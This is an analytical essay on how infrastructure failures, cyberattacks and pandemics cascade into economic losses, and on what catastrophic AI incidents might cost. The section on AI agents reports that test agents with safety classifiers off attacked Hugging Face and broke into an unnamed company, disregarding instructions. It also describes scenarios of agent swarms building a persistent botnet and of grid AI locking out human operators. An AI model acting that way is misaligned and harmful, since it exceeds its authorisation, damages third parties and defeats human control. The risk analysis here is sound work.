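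About 50 million people lived in the affected area. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. Estimates of the cost to the United States range from $4 billion to $10 billion. Canada's economic output fell by 0.7 per cent that August.

Initial reports of a blackout usually miss most of its deaths. *Lights out* (Anderson and Bell, 2012) used New York City's records from 1987 to 2005 to estimate how many people would have died over the two days of the August 2003 blackout if the power had stayed on, allowing for the weather and the season. It found about 90 extra deaths. Accidental deaths rose by 122 per cent, though with a very wide margin of error (28 to 287 per cent), and deaths from disease rose by 25 per cent (12 to 41 per cent). *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas*, a review that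 covers the study, puts the overall increase at 28 per cent. Together, these percentages imply that disease accounted for most of the extra deaths. The suggested reasons are that people climbed stairs because lifts had stopped, ambulances took longer and pharmacies closed. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* found a similar gap, with far more excess deaths than the seven that Spain officially confirmed.

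If an AI system had caused the 2003 blackout, the financial cost alone would make the event a catastrophic AI incident. It would be harder to classify by deaths. The figure of 90 deaths is above the threshold of 50 in California and New York, but it is a statistical estimate for one city, and nobody could identify the 90 people individually.

Some of the causes have little to do with AI. FirstEnergy failed to trim its trees, and American reliability rules became mandatory only after legislation in 2005. The alarm failure is more relevant. An AI monitoring tool could fail in a worse way than FirstEnergy's software did, by continuing to produce reassuring summaries instead of stopping its alerts. A second copy of a faulty AI model would also be no better a backup than FirstEnergy's second server was.

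### Two networks that need each other

In 2003 most of the damage spread within one network, but power and communications networks can also bring each other down. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010) gives the example of power stations controlled by computer servers that need electricity from those stations. In that example, losing one station blacks out more than half of the system.

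In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) calculated how much damage such a pair of networks can withstand. Their model has two networks, A and B, with the same very large number of nodes and random links within each network. Every node in A is paired with one node in B, and the two depend on each other.

The cascade starts when some nodes in A fail at random, which makes their partners in B fail too. The missing nodes break A into fragments. In the model, only the largest connected group still works, so every node outside it fails, along with its partner in B. B then breaks into different fragments because its links are different. The nodes outside B's largest group fail, along with their partners in A, and the process repeats until no more nodes fail.

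For a single network, the share of nodes that survive in the connected group, S, solves

S = p(1 − e^(−kS)),

where p is the share of nodes left after the first damage and k is the average number of links per node. The term e^(−kS) is the chance that a node has no link to the surviving group. A node therefore works if it escaped the first damage and has at least one link to the group. In the interdependent pair, the node needs such a link and so does its partner, which squares the second term:

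S = p(1 − e^(−kS))².

With k = 4, the two equations give these results:

| Nodes lost in the first damage | Share still working, single network | Share still working, interdependent pair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 96% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |
| 70% | 9% | 0% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% |

The single network shrinks smoothly as damage increases, and disappears at 75 per cent. The interdependent pair looks only somewhat weaker until damage reaches about 39 per cent, when one more percentage point destroys it completely. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review of the field, identifies this abrupt collapse as the main difference between interdependent networks and isolated ones.

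The squared term explains the abruptness because a small working group can sustain itself in a single network but cannot in a fully interdependent pair. Suppose that p = 0.61 and only 10 per cent of nodes are still in the working group. Each node then has a 33 per cent chance of a link to the group. In a single network, that is enough to support a group of 20 per cent of all nodes (0.61 × 0.33), so the group does not shrink. In the pair, both partners need a link, so the chance falls to 11 per cent (0.33 × 0.33). That supports a group of only 6.6 per cent of nodes, so the group shrinks, which lowers the chance again.

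The cascade also slows down before the final collapse, so anyone watching would think it was ending. When 39 per cent of nodes fail at the start, the first step leaves 54 per cent of all nodes working, and the next three leave 45, 41 and 39 per cent. By the twelfth step about 32 per cent are left, and each step removes less than half a percentage point. The losses then grow again until every node has failed.

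Buldyrev and colleagues also found that standard advice about network design fails when two networks depend on each other. A single network with a few highly connected hubs copes well with random failures, because most failures hit minor nodes and the hubs hold the rest together. In an interdependent pair, a hub fails if its partner in the other network fails, and that partner may be a poorly connected node that is easy to cut off. Interdependent networks with more uneven connections are therefore weaker than more even ones with the same average number of links.

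The model is too pessimistic about real infrastructure in several ways. It leaves out batteries, repair crews and geography. Its harshest assumption is that every fragment outside the largest group stops working, but in 2003 most of New England separated from the failing grid and kept its power because it had enough power stations of its own. The model is too optimistic in another respect, because it also leaves out load, which brought down the lines in Ohio.

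Full dependence is unrealistic too. Many telephone exchanges have generators, and staff can run many power stations by hand. If only a share q of nodes need their partners, and the first damage hits partners together, the equation becomes

S = p(1 − e^(−kS))(1 − q e^(−kS)).

The share of nodes that depend on the other network, q, ranges from 0 (a single network) to 1 (the full pair). With k = 4, the full pair collapses when 39 per cent of nodes fail at the start. That threshold rises to 54 per cent when q = 0.5 and 69 per cent when q = 0.2. In this version of the model, the collapse is gradual rather than abrupt when q is a third or less. Backup power at half of all sites would therefore help a great deal, even though the other half would remain exposed.

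Later studies with more realistic models cast doubt on whether interdependence is harmful at all. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2017) simulated the flow of power through a grid whose operators could use the communications network to control it during a cascade. Closer coupling between the two networks made the grid less vulnerable in all but the most extreme case. Operators can use communications to order cuts in demand, which is what FirstEnergy needed in 2003. Coupling becomes dangerous again if losing communications also shuts down power stations that could have kept running.

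### The US flight stoppage of November 2026

On 13 November 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, stopped departures across the country for more than four hours, the longest nationwide stop since the attacks of September 2001. Jalopnik's *Router In Arkansas Sparked FAA's Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that AI was not involved, although speculation had quickly centred on the agency's new AI tools for air traffic control.

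The trigger was a router, a device that directs data between networks. The contractor L3Harris was replacing an old copper line with optical fibre at a remote site in El Dorado, Arkansas. A technician tried and failed to install the router on 21 October. The technician who returned on 13 November did not know that the new fibre line had a fault, which kept the router from configuring itself properly. According to Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026), the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, told Congress that the technician forced the installation through. That set off what Bedford called "a cascading event on a backup copper line", and signals flooded the network.

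The trouble began at about 15:30 Eastern time. Older equipment became unstable as it received 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. Most modern equipment would handle that load easily. Hindustan Times' *How one router flooding the FAA’s network forced a nationwide US ground* explains that a router answering so many requests has less capacity for legitimate data, which then arrives late or not at all. Here that data included radar feeds and radio calls between controllers and pilots. The instability reached 17 of the 22 centres that handle aircraft at high altitude, then several facilities that guide planes into and out of airports.

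No centre lost all its radio frequencies and radar feeds, and about 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely. The FAA stopped departures because controllers could no longer rely on what they saw and heard. This replaced a safety problem with an economic one, which was clearly the right choice that day.

The FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights on 13 November, but not all of them resulted from the stop. Over three days, airlines cancelled more than 18,000 flights and the disruption affected more than 1.5 million passengers, according to Reuters figures in Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026). Traffic resumed at 20:15 on the first evening, but airlines spent the weekend moving aircraft and crews back into position, so the disruption to their schedules lasted much longer than the network fault.

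This mechanism differs from both earlier ones. The fault in the FAA's network created new traffic, so the total load grew, whereas in 2003 a fixed amount of power moved from failed lines to working ones.

The companies and the government still disagree about who was at fault. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router and says it has asked the manufacturer to change the software. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which makes the new router, says nobody has asked it to and that the device worked as the installer had configured it. Sheldon Jacobson, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, suggested in Scripps News' *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic* that the parties may be trying to avoid liability. On 2 December the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, asked for an independent investigation.

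Duffy has mostly emphasised old equipment. In an interview quoted by Burke (2026) in *FAA Air Traffic Ground Stop Investigation*, he said that the newer routers kept working while Cisco equipment dating from 2001 was flooded. This is plausible, but Duffy is also asking Congress for $50 billion to modernise the system, and the flood came from a new device. Old equipment that had worked for two decades failed when it interacted with new equipment that behaved differently. The risk may be highest during the years when both are running, and that period will be long. The FAA expects to convert more than 3,600 routers, and only 69 upgraded ones were operating, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*.

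Backup lines did not contain the failure. Controllers reported intermittent signals on their primary and backup lines, and the flood of traffic had started on a backup line. Bedford told Congress that the network "breaks every day" somewhere, and that spare lines usually keep passengers from noticing. Backup lines protect against a cut cable, but much less against bad traffic on a network they share with the primary lines.

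The FAA's experience with the new routers was also weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. Officials said that contractors had installed the same devices at least 68 times without trouble, and CBS News' *Ground stop proves "we have to get off old network"* reports that the FAA allowed daytime work at remote sites because the risk had historically been very low. But if 3 per cent of installations caused trouble, 68 in a row would still go smoothly about one time in eight. At a 3 per cent rate, converting 3,600 routers would cause more than 100 problems. Some of the 68 installations may also have had problems. A router in Amarillo, Texas, had been running for about three weeks when it began to malfunction on the same day as the one in El Dorado.

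Companies that connect AI agents to old systems could run into the same problem, because software agents often resend failed requests. Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and starts to receive 1,100. If the requests come from people who give up when they get no answer, the load stays at 1,100. If they come from agents that resend every failed request one second later, the failures accumulate, and after a minute the load reaches 7,000 requests a second. The well-known remedy is to make each sender wait longer after every failure, but it works only if the people who deploy the agents build it in.

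### Does AI make cascades more or less likely?

Power companies use machine learning mainly to forecast demand and the output of wind and solar farms, and to find equipment that is about to fail. Telecoms companies use it to balance traffic between radio masts and to sort fault alarms. In most of these jobs, AI advises people or adjusts settings within fixed limits. Conventional relays still handle fast disconnections on the power grid. AI has more direct control in some parts of transport, most visibly in driverless taxis.

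The 2003 blackout best illustrates how AI could lower the branching number. For an hour, accurate data about FirstEnergy's grid reached several companies, and worried people phoned the control room. A competent AI assistant could have combined the data with the calls, recognised that the grid was one failure from disaster, and recommended cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand. It would have helped much less after 16:10:36, when only equipment that acted within a fraction of a second could have made a difference.

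AI could also raise the branching number by helping companies use their equipment more fully. In the example of the five lines into a city, better forecasts might persuade the operator that it is safe to run them at 85 per cent of capacity instead of 75. Customers would get more power from the same wires, and the forecasts may be right nearly every day, but a single unexpected failure would now bring down all five lines. Whether AI makes this grid safer depends on how much of the improvement the company keeps as spare capacity, and commercial pressure favours using that capacity.

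AI also makes infrastructure more interdependent, because data centres need large amounts of power and grids that use AI tools need data centres. In July 2024, after a fault on a transmission line in northern Virginia, automatic protection at each of about 60 data centres switched the site to its own backup supply within seconds. The grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand, according to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, but operators kept it stable. Not all of the data centres were running AI, but AI is a major reason that such loads are growing.

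Driverless cars provide a small example of a power failure spreading into transport. When a blackout disabled traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the road and added to the congestion. Waymo said its cars can treat a disabled light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed. Human drivers would have coped badly in other ways, but they would not all have depended on the same small group of people for answers.

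On present evidence, AI probably lowers the branching number on ordinary days by helping operators notice trouble early. It could raise the number on the rare days when the AI fails or loses power or communications, particularly if staff have forgotten how to work without it. Nobody has measured the net effect in a real grid. In the interdependent-network model, the quantity to watch is q, the share of sites that cannot run without the other network. A power company that adds AI advice but can still run every station by hand barely changes q. Removing the manual controls to save money would raise q and move the company closer to the fully interdependent pair that collapses at 39 per cent.

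## How stopped services become economic losses, and how large these could be

Power cuts, network faults and cyberattacks do most of their economic damage by stopping work, sales and deliveries. When one company stops, its customers run short of what it sells (the downstream effect) and its suppliers lose its orders (the upstream effect). The total loss depends mainly on how much stock the customers hold, whether they can buy a substitute, and how long the stoppage lasts.

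Suppose a factory earns £1 million a day, depends on a part from one supplier, and keeps five days' stock of it. Once the stock is gone, the factory can find enough of the part elsewhere to run at 40 per cent of normal output. If the supplier stops for four days, the factory loses nothing. A ten-day stoppage costs it £3 million (five days at £600,000 each) and a twenty-day stoppage costs £9 million, so doubling the duration triples the loss. If the rival suppliers have stopped too, the factory has no substitute, and the twenty-day stoppage costs £15 million.

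A missing component worth £5 can delay the completion of a car worth £40,000, so an industry's share of the economy is a poor guide to the damage its failure would do.

Companies can make up some of the loss later. A carmaker can add shifts, and someone who wanted a car in September may still buy one in December. But a restaurant can't recover the sales from dinners it didn't serve, and a late cancer diagnosis may do permanent harm.

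### NotPetya, from Ukrainian tax software to Merck

The best-studied case is NotPetya, malicious software that Russian military intelligence released on 27 June 2017 to cripple Ukrainian organisations. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) describes how it entered through M.E.Doc, accounting software that Ukrainian companies used for tax reporting. The attackers had hidden a backdoor in the software, which let them reach most companies operating in Ukraine, including the local offices of multinationals.

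From there NotPetya spread using two tools. EternalBlue, which the US National Security Agency had developed and hackers had leaked that April, attacked Windows computers that lacked a recent Microsoft patch. Mimikatz then took administrators' passwords from the memory of those computers, and NotPetya used them to enter patched computers too. A single unpatched machine could therefore expose a whole company. NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but paying would not have helped because its makers had not kept track of the decryption codes.

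In Ukraine, the NotPetya attack interrupted banks, power, airports and metro services, according to EuRepoC (2023), a European database of cyber incidents. Abroad, it halted a port in Mumbai and hit the Danish shipping company Maersk, which had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs over ten days. Maersk lost about $300 million, although its volume fell by only 20 per cent because staff handled the rest by hand. The drug company Merck lost about $670 million in 2017 and could not fill orders for some products, including vaccines. It claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers and settled by January 2024 (Paganini, 2024, *Merck settles with insurers regarding a $1.4 billion claim over NotPetya damages*). The advertising group WPP lost only about $15 million, partly because it had never fully integrated its computer systems.

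Crosignani and colleagues identified eight listed companies that NotPetya hit directly, which together reported about $1.8 billion in losses. The researchers then compared the profits of those companies' customers with the profits of similar firms that did not buy from them. The customers' profitability fell by 1.3 percentage points more, according to *Cyberattacks and Supply Chain Disruptions* (2021), a Liberty Street Economics summary of the research. That implies the customers lost about $7.3 billion, four times what the eight companies lost.

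The loss fell mainly on customers who could not easily switch, because they had few other suppliers in the same industry or their supplier made something specialised. Crosignani and colleagues found no significant effect on the eight companies' suppliers, or on the customers of their customers.

The cascade stopped after one round, so a model with a constant branching number does not fit it. If each dollar of loss had always caused four more, the next round would have cost $29 billion and the one after that $117 billion. The affected customers kept up their investment and employment by using up cash and borrowing from banks, which NotPetya had not disabled outside Ukraine. The researchers warn that the outcome could have been much worse if the banks had been unable to lend.

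Estimates of the total are rough. MLex's *Biggest cyberattack ever caused 15 billion loss to customers* puts customers' losses about twice as high as the 2021 revision of the study does. The White House estimated total damage at more than $10 billion. The eight companies are also a small sample, since Maersk's head of information security said about 600 companies were damaged, according to Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US Firms*.

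AI played no known part in NotPetya, but how the losses spread depended little on who wrote the code. A Merck customer short of vaccines would have been just as short if an AI agent had caused the stoppage. The fourfold ratio may not hold for AI incidents, however, because NotPetya left most of its victims' competitors working. An AI-assisted attack on many companies, or a failure in a model they all use, could disable a supplier and the companies that could replace it on the same day.

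### Jaguar Land Rover

In late August 2025, hackers broke into the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover. The company shut down its computer systems, and its factories stopped for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), a British body that classifies cyber incidents, estimated that the attack cost the United Kingdom £1.9 billion (range £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion). The attack on this one company affected more than 5,000 organisations.

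Here the damage fell mostly on suppliers. JLR buys from nearly 1,000 direct suppliers, which buy from thousands more, and many of them had no customer to replace it. Some cut pay or laid off staff, and the owner of at least one took out a personally backed loan to keep the business going. The NotPetya study found no detectable effect on suppliers, but it relied on data about large, mostly listed companies, which tend to have many customers and plenty of cash, unlike a small firm that makes seat brackets for one carmaker.

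A temporary stoppage can cause lasting losses if suppliers run out of cash. A supplier that can pay its bills for six weeks would survive a five-week stoppage but not an eight-week one, and if it closed, JLR would have to find another source before it could build cars again. The Cyber Monitoring Centre assumed that JLR would keep its key suppliers solvent. The British government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan, according to Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover profit slumps after cyber attack* (2026).

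The estimate depends heavily on how quickly production recovers. In the Centre's model, JLR's British factories lose £108 million a week in profit and fixed costs during the stoppage, or £540 million over five weeks. The model then assumes that production rises in a straight line from 8 October to early January. Over those nearly 13 weeks, the factories lose about half their normal output, which comes to about £690 million. In this model, the slow restart therefore costs the carmaker more than the stoppage, before counting what it recovers by running at 120 per cent of capacity for the following three months.

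JLR recovered faster than that. Eastern Eye's *Jaguar Land Rover production plunges 43 per cent following devastating cyber attack* reports that output was back to normal by mid-November. Output over the last three months of 2025 was 43 per cent lower than a year earlier, while the Centre's assumptions imply a fall of about 56 per cent. The £1.9 billion estimate is therefore probably somewhat too high for the losses it covers, though it leaves out JLR's foreign plants and suppliers.

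The hack cost JLR about $350 million and the country about $2.5 billion, according to *Probe links Russia to Jaguar hack* (Goldman, Bradley and colleagues, 2026). JLR's figure is lower than the model's estimate of its loss from the stoppage alone, so it presumably leaves out most of the lost profit. Even so, JLR did not have to pay for most of the harm to its suppliers, so it had too little reason to spend money on preventing that harm.

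### COVID-19, a shock to workers and customers

A pandemic stops companies by taking away their workers and customers, in nearly every industry and country at once. The World Health Organization estimated that COVID-19 led to about 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, including deaths from other causes that hospitals could have prevented if they hadn't been overloaded. World output fell by about 3 per cent in 2020. Stix and colleagues cite two estimates of the total economic cost, one of $13.8 trillion up to 2024 and one of $15 trillion. Both are more than a thousand times the White House's estimate of the damage from NotPetya.

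Some of the worst shortages came a year or more after the first lockdowns. In early 2020, carmakers expected a long slump and cancelled orders for computer chips. Chip manufacturers gave that capacity to makers of laptops and games consoles, which people stuck at home were buying. When demand for cars returned sooner than expected, the carmakers had to wait, and in 2021 many of their factories stood idle for lack of cheap chips. Chip manufacturers could not quickly add capacity because new plants take years to build.

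World output passed its 2019 level in 2021, a fast recovery from so large a shock. The pandemic had left factories, roads and software intact. But most large estimates of the cost compare output with what forecasters had expected before the pandemic, and by that measure the losses continued for years.

If AI helped someone create a pandemic, COVID-19 would be a direct guide to the economic effects, though a deadlier disease would keep more people at home for longer. COVID-19 is a weaker guide to a large cyberattack. After a cyberattack, staff are still healthy and can go back to working on paper, as Maersk's did. But the power and internet stayed on during COVID-19, so tens of millions of people could work from home, and a large cyberattack could prevent that.

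### Pricing a blackout that has not happened

No AI disaster on this scale has happened, so analysts have to estimate the losses from assumptions. Stix and colleagues estimated a cost of $2.26 trillion for a RAND scenario in which AI systems that manage power grids impose longer and longer blackouts and lock out human operators.

Their method multiplies the electricity that customers want but cannot get by the value of lost load, an estimate of what each missing megawatt-hour (MWh) costs the people who go without it. The value is far higher than the price of electricity, because a bakery that loses power also loses its bread. The calculation has four steps:

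1. Customers in the EU and the United States bought 2,697 and 3,874 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, or about 1,643 between them in three months. A terawatt-hour is a million MWh.
2. The blackouts last three months and leave between 5 and 15 per cent of demand unmet. That is 82 million to 246 million MWh.
3. Each missing MWh costs between $10,000 and $15,000, a range taken from estimates for outages of 8 to 16 hours.
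4. The low figures multiply to $0.82 trillion and the high ones to $3.69 trillion, and the average is $2.26 trillion. (The original table gives the low result as $0.82 billion, a slip for trillion.)

Only the first step uses measured data. The three months and the 5 to 15 per cent of demand do not come from the scenario, and halving either would halve the estimate. Averaging the two extremes also gives a slightly higher result than the middle assumptions, which are 10 per cent of demand at $12,500 per MWh and give $2.05 trillion.

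The value of lost load is harder to judge. The EU and the United States together produce about $49 trillion of output a year, or roughly $7,400 for every MWh they use. At $10,000 to $15,000 per missing MWh, losing a tenth of the electricity would cost about a sixth of output. That is plausible for a sudden cut, which spoils food and halts machines halfway through a job. Over three months, people would adapt by running generators and moving work to the hours when they had power, and a government could ration electricity so that aluminium smelters stopped before hospitals did. But food, fuel and medicine would also run low, and companies that could survive a week of shortages might not survive three months. I can only guess whether each missing MWh would cost more or less than in a sudden cut, because nobody has measured the value of lost load in a rich economy over three months.

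The blackout is the third cheapest of the 12 scenarios for which Stix and colleagues estimated a cost:

| Scenario | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI steals from financial systems | $3 billion | The scenario's own "billions of dollars" |
| AI email assistant makes people distrustful | $6.3 billion a year | One percentage point more American adults with an anxiety disorder |
| Grid-management AI imposes blackouts | $2.26 trillion | Unserved electricity times value of lost load |
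| AI drones set off a US-China conflict | $5.5 trillion | Two estimates of lost world output |
| "CyberChain Reaction" lockout | $13.3 trillion | Two hurricanes, scaled up to the whole United States |
| AI helps terrorists release bioweapons | $14.4 trillion | Average of the two COVID-19 estimates |
| Humanity shuts down an automated economy | $16.7 trillion | A 15 per cent fall in output, as in the Great Depression |
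| AI releases a far deadlier virus | $120 trillion | 2 to 2.8 billion deaths at $50,000 each |
| Human extinction (four scenarios) | $543.5 trillion | Average of the world's total wealth and an older estimate |

Some of these estimates are much weaker than the one for the blackout. The upper figure for the lockout, $25.4 trillion, comes from assuming that the United States would lose the same share of its annual output as Puerto Rico did to Hurricane Maria in 2017. But Maria destroyed homes and power lines, which a lockout would leave intact. The estimate for the virus scenario depends mostly on valuing each life at $50,000. American regulators use more than $10 million when they assess safety rules. Even at $1 million per life, two billion deaths would come to $2,000 trillion, nearly four times the estimate for human extinction.

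The table also has no entries between $6.3 billion and $2.26 trillion. NotPetya falls in that gap, and so would most of the catastrophic AI incidents that seem likely in the next few years.

In 2023, the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies published a comparable estimate for a cyberattack on a major payments system that disrupts business around the world. They modelled lost output in 107 countries over five years, at three levels of severity. The losses ranged from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion, with a weighted average of $3.5 trillion, which is near the low end because the milder versions carry most of the weight. These figures assume that the attack happens. The expected cost also depends on the probability of an attack, which can't be determined from past events. Using the average loss, a 1 per cent chance each year would mean an expected cost of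 $35 billion a year, and a 0.1 per cent chance would mean $3.5 billion.

### Why the average loss is so hard to estimate

Losses from disasters often have a heavy tail, which means that extreme events, though rare, are common enough to dominate the total. The simplest example is the Pareto distribution. If m is the smallest loss that counts, the chance that a loss exceeds x is

P(loss > x) = (m/x)^a,

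where a smaller exponent a means a heavier tail. The mean loss is the minimum, m, plus the sum of these chances over all larger values of x. For a above 1, that gives

mean = m + m/(a − 1) = am/(a − 1).

With a = 1.2 the mean is 6m, and with a = 1.05 it is 21m. Ordinary events are almost the same size in both cases, with half of all losses below 1.8m in the first and below 1.9m in the second. The means differ because of the extremes. The worst 1 per cent of events cause about 46 per cent of all damage when a = 1.2 and about 80 per cent when a = 1.05. At a = 1 or below, the mean is infinite.

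An analyst would need a lot of data to tell these two cases apart. The standard error of an estimate of *a* is roughly *a* divided by the square root of the number of events. With 50 events and a true value of 1.2, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 0.87 to 1.53, so the data would fit a mean of 2.9m and an infinite mean about equally well. Separating 1.2 from 1.05 would take around 250 events. There have not been 250 cyberattacks on the scale of NotPetya, and there may be no catastrophic AI incidents to count.

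Real losses have a limit, because a disaster can't destroy more than there is. Suppose that m is $1 billion and that no loss can exceed $100 trillion, a little less than the world's annual output. The mean then falls from $6 billion to $5.5 billion at a = 1.2, and from $21 billion to about $9.8 billion at a = 1.05. More than half of the $21 billion mean came from losses larger than the limit. An estimate of the average loss from AI disasters can therefore depend mostly on events that nobody has seen, including some too large to be possible.

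*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to work with so little data. It divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. An analyst who relies on the historical record counts only the first group. To go beyond that record, one team would write detailed scenarios, and a separate team of insurance underwriters would estimate the probability and cost of each. Decision-makers would then combine the results, and the process would repeat.

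American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In 2024 a government programme asked them to estimate their losses from a car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta. The instructions specified 100 pounds of TNT, 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium and a light wind from the south-west. No such attack has happened, but insurers can estimate their losses by counting the buildings and employees they cover downwind.

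The basic model adds up the losses from events that arrive at random, so the expected annual loss is the average number of events per year times the average loss per event. If the record contains one $10 billion attack per decade, the expected loss is $1 billion a year. Suppose the writers then describe a $500 billion attack, and the underwriters give it a 1 in 200 chance each year. This adds $2.5 billion to the expected annual loss, more than all the attacks in the record contribute. If the underwriters decide the plot requires five unlikely steps and reduce the chance to 1 in 10,000, it adds only $50 million. Carpenter and colleagues argue that the method can correct exaggerated fears as well as complacency, and that keeping the two teams independent helps because people who have spent weeks on a story tend to find it convincing.

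The method estimates the size of losses better than their probability. Underwriters can estimate the cost of a stopped port from past stoppages, but they have no claims history from which to infer how often AI agents will stop one. The results also depend on the choice of loss distribution. The simplest version of Carpenter and colleagues' model uses an exponential distribution, under which 1 in 22,000 events causes a loss more than ten times the average. Under a Pareto distribution with a = 1.2, 1 in 136 does. They go on to a more general model, but using the simple one to set insurance premiums would badly underprice the worst cases.

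### Could AI agents do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September 2026, according to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*. Discussing the attack on Hugging Face that July, Amodei argued that a more capable swarm of agents with a similar disregard for instructions could have caused catastrophic damage. Within 6 to 12 months, he wrote, such a swarm might be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", a network of hijacked computers under one controller. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet* quotes him as putting the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

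In the months after August 2025, before the essay appeared, John Halstead of the Centre for the Governance of AI argued against estimates this large in Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*. He pointed out that NotPetya, possibly the costliest cyberattack in history, did $10 billion of damage, and that very large attacks usually cost hundreds of millions of dollars. In the same article, Bruce Schneier said that experiments in telling an AI to break into a network had produced poor results, and that AI would help defenders more than attackers in the long run.

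Halstead and Schneier's doubts about capability, which are part of that argument, no longer hold in their original form, because by July 2026 OpenAI's agents had broken into a real company that nobody had told them to attack. Schneier did expect attackers' tools to improve, and he called the interim "kind of scary".

Halstead's point about past costs has held up better, though the heavy tail weakens it. If a is between 1.05 and 1.2, between 1 in 23 and 1 in 36 attacks at least as bad as NotPetya would cost more than $200 billion. If the world sees one attack at least as bad as NotPetya each decade, one costing more than $200 billion would happen every 230 to 360 years, a chance of 0.3 to 0.4 per cent a year. The historical record does not rule out an attack of the size Amodei describes, but it gives no reason to expect one by September 2027, so his forecast depends on AI having raised the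 odds many times over.

Several security professionals dismissed the forecast within days. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 15 September 2026) quotes Greg Notch of the security company Expel, who called the malicious swarm "far-fetched" and complained that Amodei had not shown how the idea would become reality. Numa Dhamani of iVerify said that the internet consists of too many different networks and technologies for anyone to take over all of it. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, pointed to the cost. An ordinary botnet costs almost nothing to run because it uses its victims' devices, but AI agents need models and computing power. A company that sells access to a model can cut the attackers off, and attackers who run an open model have to pay for the computing themselves.

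Lee's objection is the most specific, and it would probably limit a swarm that had to rent its computers. The objection would matter less if the agents broke into data centres or used stolen cloud accounts, because their victims would pay for the computing. Sabin also notes that OpenAI had switched off safety classifiers for the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, so the agents' behaviour is weaker evidence of how publicly sold models would behave.

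Dhamani is probably right about the whole internet, but the damage does not require taking all of it down. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global impact. The CrowdStrike outage cost large American companies about $5.4 billion in direct losses. If customers lost four times as much as the companies hit directly, as they did after NotPetya, $200 billion of total damage would take $40 billion of direct losses, or between seven and eight times those from the CrowdStrike outage. Attacking the power supply would be a more direct way to cause that much damage. At $10,000 per MWh, $200 billion is the value of about two days of all the electricity used in the United States.

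The evidence since then has not settled the dispute. In October 2026, Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens* relayed an Axios report that many people inside AI companies expected a catastrophic event within 6 to 12 months, most likely a cyberattack. They may know about models that the public has not seen, but they are Amodei's colleagues and competitors and share much of his information and many of his assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company did not regard such scenarios as inevitable.

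The large outages of November 2026 do not support the forecast either. Investigators and the companies involved traced the failures at Microsoft, the FAA and the bank JPMorgan Chase to technical faults, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. By early December no AI attack had caused close to $100 billion of damage, but Amodei's forecast was less than three months old and covers March to September 2027.

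## How markets and banks enlarge or absorb the shock

The companies that NotPetya left short of supplies coped partly by borrowing from banks that were still operating. Finance can absorb a shock by spreading one company's loss over many lenders and several years. It can also enlarge a shock, as it did in 2008, when losses on American mortgages led to a world recession. Trouble spreads through finance in four main ways: unpaid debts, forced sales of assets, runs by depositors, and automated traders reacting to one another. An AI incident could set off any of them without directly affecting a bank, if it hurt enough companies that owe banks money.

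### Unpaid debts

Suppose bank A owes bank B £10 million but has only £4 million. B owes bank C £10 million and has £3 million of its own. A pays B the £4 million. B now has £7 million and pays all of it to C, so C loses £3 million even though it never dealt with A.

Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, turned this into a general rule. Each bank pays the smaller of what it owes and what it has, including what other banks pay it:

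payment by bank i = min(Lᵢ, eᵢ + Σⱼ sⱼᵢpⱼ).

Here Lᵢ is everything bank i owes, eᵢ is its own resources, pⱼ is what bank j pays out in total, and sⱼᵢ is the share of j's debts that it owes to i. Banks often owe one another in circles, so what A can pay may depend on C, which depends on B, which depends on A. Eisenberg and Noe proved that a consistent set of payments always exists, and that under mild conditions there is only one. It can be found by first assuming that every bank pays in full, then reducing the payments of those that cannot, and repeating until nothing changes. The rule assumes that creditors are paid before shareholders and that a failed bank pays the same fraction of each debt, as *Clearing Payment Vector* explains.

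In this model, the loss passes from A to B and C without growing. A is £6 million short, so B loses the £3 million it would have had left over and C loses the other £3 million. The total loss grows only if failure itself is costly. If legal fees, delay and hurried sales use up half of what a failed bank has, A pays £2 million, B pays £2.5 million, and C loses £7.5 million. Together, B and C then lose £10.5 million.

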